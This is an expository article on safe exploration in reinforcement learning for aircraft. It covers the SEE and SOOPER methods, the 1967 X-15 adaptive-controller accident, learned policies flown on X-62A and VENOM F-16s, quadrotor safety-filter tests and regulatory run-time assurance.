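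Computing time also limits SEE. Identifying every impossible outcome is NP-hard, so SEE uses a faster test that may leave some of them in the model. In the worst case, this test still takes time proportional to $N^3M^3$, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs and $M$ is the largest number of possible outcomes for a pair. For a machine with two state variables and one control, halving the grid spacing multiplies $N$ by 8 and $M$ by about 4, so the worst case takes roughly 33,000 times longer. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with neural networks but do not test this in the paper.

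The process ends at what they call an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as certain as data from the zone can make it. Some safe states may remain outside the zone permanently. In the drone example with $L=2$ and the coarse grid, three quarters of the yard is safe, but the learner can never establish this.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

A learner that cannot show that an action is safe can also abstain and let something else decide. Some methods assume an emergency stop that works in any state. This may suit a slow robot on a factory floor, but a helicopter cannot stop in mid-air. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner cannot end a trial early to avoid a violation. On an aircraft, abstaining requires a fallback that can keep flying, and the learner must hand over control early enough for the fallback to recover.

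Deciding when to hand over is the difficult part. The simplest rule is to do so whenever the present state is too far from any on record, but distance alone does not show whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl and colleagues, uses predicted cost instead. Before executing an action, their algorithm, SOOPER, estimates the total cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy that the engineer supplied, called a policy prior. The learner keeps control only if

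$$c_{\text{so far}}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s,a)<d$$

where $c_{\text{so far}}$ is the discounted cost already incurred in this run, $Q_c(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come and $d$ is the budget. To make the estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds a charge wherever its model is uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by training several neural networks on the same data and comparing their predictions.

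Suppose the budget is 5 and the run has already accumulated a cost of 2, ignoring discounting. The networks predict a further cost of 2, and their predictions are close together, so the margin added for uncertainty is only 0.5. The total of 4.5 is within the budget, and the learner may act. If the predictions differed more and the margin rose to 1.5, the total would be 5.5 and the cautious policy would take over. With more data from similar states, the predictions may converge, and the learner could then take the same action.

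SOOPER improves its policy inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 30 and a safe alternative would earn 50, the learner has a reason to avoid the handover. The filter-trained docking agents had no such reason because they could keep earning reward while the filter corrected them. SOOPER also rewards the learner for visiting uncertain states, so it gathers data that can make more actions acceptable.

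Wendl and colleagues prove only that, with high probability, the expected cost of each policy flown in training stays within the budget. Their proof assumes that the engineer knows how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and that the cautious policy meets the budget under every model consistent with what is known at the start.

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. With five runs per task, it stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. It also earned at least as much reward as any competing method that stayed within the budget. In another simulation, SOOPER learned safely from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps.

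The strongest test used a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times a second, despite delays in the steering and position measurements. Over five training runs, the car's reward roughly doubled compared with the cautious policy, while its average cost stayed within the budget. This is evidence that a fallback can protect a learner whose model is imperfect. But a car that hits a tyre can usually drive again, so limiting only the average cost is more acceptable here than on a helicopter. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without resets between runs to future work.

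### What the learner cannot find out

All of these methods limit what the learner can discover, because each relies on knowledge that it did not obtain by exploring.

| Method | What the engineer must supply | What the learner cannot discover |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's demonstrations | Flights of the task and the form of the model | Manoeuvres that the model wrongly predicts will fail |
| Returnability | A belief about the dynamics and a required probability of return | Anything beyond a one-way step, even if it is safe |
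| SHERPA | Bounds on the dynamics and a sensor that detects fatal states | States with no backup that works for every model within the bounds |
| SEE | A model that includes the truth, a non-empty safe zone and $L$ | Safe states too far from the zone for $L$ to certify |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy, a calibrated model and a cost budget | Actions whose pessimistic cost estimate never falls below the budget |

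If the assumed uncertainty is too large, the learner loses some of these opportunities but stays safe. If it is too small, the learner may enter an irrecoverable state while still calculating that it is safe. In the SHERPA example, suppose that a weak battery reduces the drone's deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, below the assumed minimum of 2. SHERPA still approves the descent to 6 metres because the backup passes every check. But stopping now takes 8 metres, so the drone hits the ground at 2 metres per second while following that backup.

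In the SEE example, suppose the wind rises abruptly to 1.2 metres per step beyond 8 metres, where a building no longer shelters the yard. The calculation with $L=1.1$ has certified positions up to 10 metres. The drone's first measurement beyond 8 metres would reveal the mistake, but by then, even flying back at full speed, it drifts outward by 0.2 metres per step and reaches the fence about 60 steps later.

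Yang and colleagues show that SEE remains safe even with an incorrect model, as long as its worst prediction is at least as bad as what really happens. For example, if the wind sometimes blew towards the pad, the assumed range of 0 to 2 metres would be wrong, but the drone would be no closer to the fence. An engineer can therefore concentrate on the errors that would make a dangerous action look safe.

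Their advice on choosing $L$ is harder to follow. They suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, but never going below the true value. An engineer who does not know the true value cannot tell when to stop, and every reduction appears to help because it enlarges the safe zone. They also describe estimating $L$ from recorded data, using the largest differences between pairs of similar trials. In the sheltered part of the yard, the wind never varies, so this estimate would be 1. With $L=1$, SEE would certify every position as far as the fence in a single round, including positions from which the drone cannot return.

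## Full-size aircraft under self-adjusting and learned controllers

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, a rocket-powered NASA and US Air Force research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Its controller, the Honeywell MH-96, used a fixed rule to adjust a few of its own settings in flight. This was adaptive control, not reinforcement learning, since it involved no reward or learned policy. The accident is relevant to safe exploration because the rule found the limit of stable flight by repeatedly approaching it with a pilot aboard. The learned policies that have since flown F-16s appear to change only between flights.

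### How the X-15's controller tuned itself

The X-15's control surfaces worked well in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of its flights. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals. A controller suited to one end of this range would have been far too weak or too strong at the other.

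For each axis of rotation, the MH-96 compared the aircraft's turning rate $\omega$ with the rate $\omega_m$ that an ideal aircraft would reach under the same pilot command. It then moved the surfaces in proportion to the difference. In simplified form,

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=b\,k\,(\omega_m-\omega)$$

where $b$ is the turning effect of the surfaces and $k$ is the gain, the setting that the controller adjusted. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the ideal closely. But sensors and surfaces take time to respond, so above some critical value of $bk$ each correction arrives too late and the aircraft oscillates.

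The MH-96 kept the gain close to that critical value. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule. A filter picked out the part of the controller's output that oscillated about once every two seconds, where they expected instability to appear. The controller then calculated

$$y=|\tilde\delta|-k_{\text{set}}$$

where $\tilde\delta$ is the filtered output and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. It lowered the gain when $y$ was positive and raised it when $y$ was negative.

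This rule has a weakness in thin air. As an invented example, suppose oscillation starts when $bk$ reaches 10. The critical gain is then 2 low in the atmosphere, where $b$ is 5, and 20 higher up, where $b$ is 0.5. If the hardware limits the gain to 8, the controller raises it to 8 at high altitude without ever detecting an oscillation. If the gain has not fallen by the time the aircraft descends to where $b$ is 5 again, $bk$ is 40, four times the critical value. NASA reported in 1971 that the gains did go to their maximum at high altitude.

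The same report also lists advantages. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way at almost every flight condition where its control surfaces were effective, and engineers did not need accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics in advance. Pilots generally rated its handling at least as highly as that of the other two X-15s, which had conventional controllers. But the controller could respond to pilot commands as if they were oscillation and reduce the gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain rose above its critical value in flight, and saturated electronics and slack in the mechanical parts then made the aircraft's motion grow instead of settle.

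The fatal flight was the 65th with this controller. After 64 flights without a loss, the chance of losing the aircraft could still have been as high as 4.6 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

### From an electrical fault to break-up

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence to the second.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
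| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:27 | He switches his attitude display to a second mode |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive at 45 degrees |
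| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces between their limits |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical fault that started the sequence came from a commercial motor that had flown on an X-15 before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. NASA (2015) explains that the designers had not analysed the motor's hardware. They assumed it would work in all flight conditions and did not know that it contained a high-voltage component that would arc in thin air.

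Spatial disorientation, a false sense of one's own motion or attitude, is a less certain cause. The accident board raised it because Adams was thought to be susceptible, but Barshi and colleagues treat this as speculation and find no evidence that it affected him during the climb or the experiments. They find better evidence that he misread a display that had two modes. After he took direct control of the rockets, his commands matched the mode that was not selected. He was also extremely busy, and the ground controllers who could see erratic data kept reassuring him. Thirty-six seconds before he reported the spin, one told him he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off at the first clear signs of trouble.

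The MH-96 was responsible for the last stage of the accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from its oscillating control surfaces, which were moving at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. At that speed, a 30-degree swing takes more than a second, and by then the aircraft may already need the opposite correction.

The aircraft probably had enough height to recover from the dive. Dydek and colleagues put it at 118,000 feet (36 kilometres) and Mach 4.7 when it came out of the spin. By the formula used for the diving fighter, levelling out at 5 g would take about 15 kilometres of height. This is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out the time to roll upright and the thin air that would have weakened the pull at first. The pitch recovery failed with the controller still engaged and oscillating.

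Adams could have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took direct control, as the procedure required, but Barshi and colleagues say he apparently forgot. They also criticise the design for allowing a fault in the automatic system to interfere with the pilot's control.

The MH-96 included an optional automatic limit on acceleration, but the limit was part of the controller itself. An independent safety filter could have kept working when the controller failed. Dydek and colleagues report that the aircraft experienced 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways as it broke up.

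### Safer ways to adapt

Dydek and colleagues tested whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and entered a spin from which, unlike the real aircraft, it never recovered. The controller's gain also oscillated.

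They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces. When a surface is already at its limit, the aircraft falls behind the ideal response, and a simple adaptive rule treats the whole difference $e$ as a sign that its settings are wrong. It may then demand still more from a surface that has no more to give. The new controller calculates the part of the error that comes from the limit, $e_\Delta$, and adapts only to the rest:

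$$e_u=e-e_\Delta$$

In the simulation, this controller recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre, which is good evidence that the new design handles a damaged control surface better. But Dydek and colleagues go too far in claiming that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. They chose the fault because it reproduced much of the accident, and they did not model the misread display. The real disturbance also affected the aircraft's instruments, and it ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin.

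NASA took a more cautious approach for its Space Launch System rocket, adding adaptive software to a fixed controller already designed by conventional methods. The software increases the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and reduces it when the software detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013 NASA tested the software over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories on an F/A-18 fighter whose controls imitated the rocket's slower motion. Like the MH-96, the software changed a setting by a fixed rule and did not learn from a reward.

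### Learned policies on the X-62A and VENOM F-16s

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test other controllers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it for dogfights in which a learned policy, trained in simulation, flew the aircraft. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the aircraft carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while software flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet.

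In April 2026 the school ran two test programmes on the X-62A in parallel. In the first, HAVE HEAT, software used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. The published figures do not include failed attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them. Even if the software broke no limits in the eight flights, its true violation rate could be as high as 31 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence.

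The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to hard constraints. In an Air Force release, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler says the school put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from breaking operational limits set by its users. This is what a safety filter does, but Kohler does not name the limits, explain what happens when an agent reaches one, or report how often the rules intervened and whether they ever failed. The release is therefore evidence that such rules have flown, but it can't be used to judge how well they work.

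DARPA has since moved to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is part of the VENOM programme, which adds a kit for automatic control without changing the jet's core software. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents and, later, groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

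The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA to Receive Raytheon's PhantomStrike Radar* (2025) reports that the X-62A's pilots can also disengage the agent independently. Neither the Air Force release nor DARPA's announcement describes the conditions, if any, under which these aircraft disengage an agent automatically. That matters because a switch helps only if the pilot uses it in time, whereas the F-16's ground collision system takes over by itself. In the fighter's 60-degree dive, a pilot who took three seconds to notice the danger and take control would have to start at 1,400 metres instead of 750. Testers can allow for this delay by flying high and keeping clear of other aircraft, but relying on a switch is still risky. In the X-15 accident, Adams could have turned off his controller, but under a heavy workload he left it on.

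The arrangement will not work on aircraft without pilots, where automatic limits would have to do more of what the cockpit pilot does now. Copp reports that the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed AI-enabled warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028.

### Moving the exploration into simulation

The published accounts of the X-62A and VENOM flights do not describe any agent changing its policy in the air. According to The Aviationist, testers use machine learning to refine the agent with flight data afterwards, so the learning appears to take place on the ground. The flights show that software agents can control a fighter with a pilot standing by to take over, and probably also under independent limits. They do not test safe exploration, because the agents do not appear to explore in flight.

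Keeping exploration in the simulator, where crashes are harmless, is a sensible way to protect an expensive aircraft. After training, the designer can also remove the random choices the learner used to explore, so that the same situation always leads to the same command.

Some risk remains, because the first flight of every new policy tests whether the simulator was right. Suppose a team flies a policy eight times without trouble, retrains it on the recorded data and flies the new version. The eight flights are evidence about the simulator and the old policy, but the new policy may choose commands that the old one never chose. The model helicopter faced the same risk whenever it flew a retrained policy.

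A simulator also cannot reveal a fault that its designers left out of it. To simulate the arcing, the X-15's designers would have needed to know about the motor's high-voltage component. Even if a fault is in the model, a limited set of simulated flights may miss it. Jeb Orr, who helped reanalyze the accident, told NASA that designers relying only on simulation might not have found the MH-96's oscillation. His group used an older mathematical technique that estimates how a part with limits, such as a control surface with a maximum speed, responds to oscillations of different sizes. With it, engineers can calculate which oscillations will sustain themselves instead of waiting for one to appear in a simulated flight.

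### A learned spacecraft controller on quadrotors

A laboratory test at much lower risk gives more detail about how a policy and filter behave outside simulation. Dunlap and colleagues flew small quadrotors in a cage so that they moved like a spacecraft inspecting another one. They had trained the policies entirely in simulation, with a reward for each point inspected and a penalty for fuel use, but no filter or penalty for unsafe flight. They added a smallest-correction filter afterwards, with limits on speed and on distance from the other spacecraft.

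In one run, the filter often had to slow a policy down. The spacecraft then flew slightly closer to its target and missed some of the points, but its total change in velocity was 10 metres a second lower, so it used less fuel. The filter did not affect what the policy learned, because the policy was already fixed.

To test the filter on its own, the researchers paired it with a conventional controller set to steer towards a collision. The filter stopped the simulated spacecraft at the required distance of 10 metres. But the quadrotor followed the simulated path imperfectly and crossed the limit, which the filter could not correct because it received only the simulated position in this run. One centimetre in the cage represented 65 centimetres in space, so even a small tracking error could breach the limit.

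The researchers then gave the filter the measured position. This time both the simulated spacecraft and the quadrotor crossed the limit, but they stayed close to it because the condition that limits how fast the safety margin $h$ may shrink also requires a negative margin to grow. With $\alpha(h)=0.1h$, as in the docking example, a margin of −0.2 must grow by at least 0.02 a second. The filter therefore prevented a collision but did not keep the vehicles within the limit. Such a crossing would be harmless if the limit included enough spare distance, but it could be fatal at the edge of the viable set.

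Measurement noise also affected the learned policy, making its thrust commands jerky and causing its path to drift towards the wall of the cage. A second filter, which modelled the quadrotor instead of the spacecraft, intervened before the quadrotor hit the wall. The spacecraft filter could not have done this because its model did not include the wall.

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the policy and filter were robust to disturbances, and that minor improvements would assure safety in all scenarios. The second conclusion is too strong for a test with six runs on simulated positions and three on measured ones, all from the same starting point. The test is better evidence that a filter can greatly reduce the harm from a policy trained without safety in mind, if the filter has accurate measurements and a margin for measurement errors.

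### Approving a controller that keeps learning

Civil aviation authorities have mostly addressed systems that stop learning before they enter service. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. Neither document gives manufacturers an approved way to let a flight controller explore in service.

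One reason for this caution is that test evidence applies to the version of the controller that was tested. If the policy changes after every flight, that evidence may no longer apply, and a regulator would need some other reason to believe that every later version will be safe.

A fixed filter can provide that reason. ASTM International's standard F3269, on run-time assurance for aircraft, describes this approach. A trusted monitor and recovery function act together as a switching filter that guards a function too complex to verify by conventional means. Engineers can test the monitor and recovery function thoroughly, and need not repeat all of that work whenever the complex function changes. The approach could apply to a policy that learns in flight, as long as learning cannot alter the monitor or recovery function.

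The safety of the aircraft still depends on how often the policy triggers the recovery. Suppose the recovery fails once in 10,000 uses. If the policy triggers it once in 100 flight hours, the aircraft would crash about once in a million hours. If the policy began to explore and triggered it ten times an hour, the aircraft would crash about once in 1,000 hours, even with the same filter. An authority that approved a filter for a learning controller would therefore also need to limit how often the controller could rely on it.
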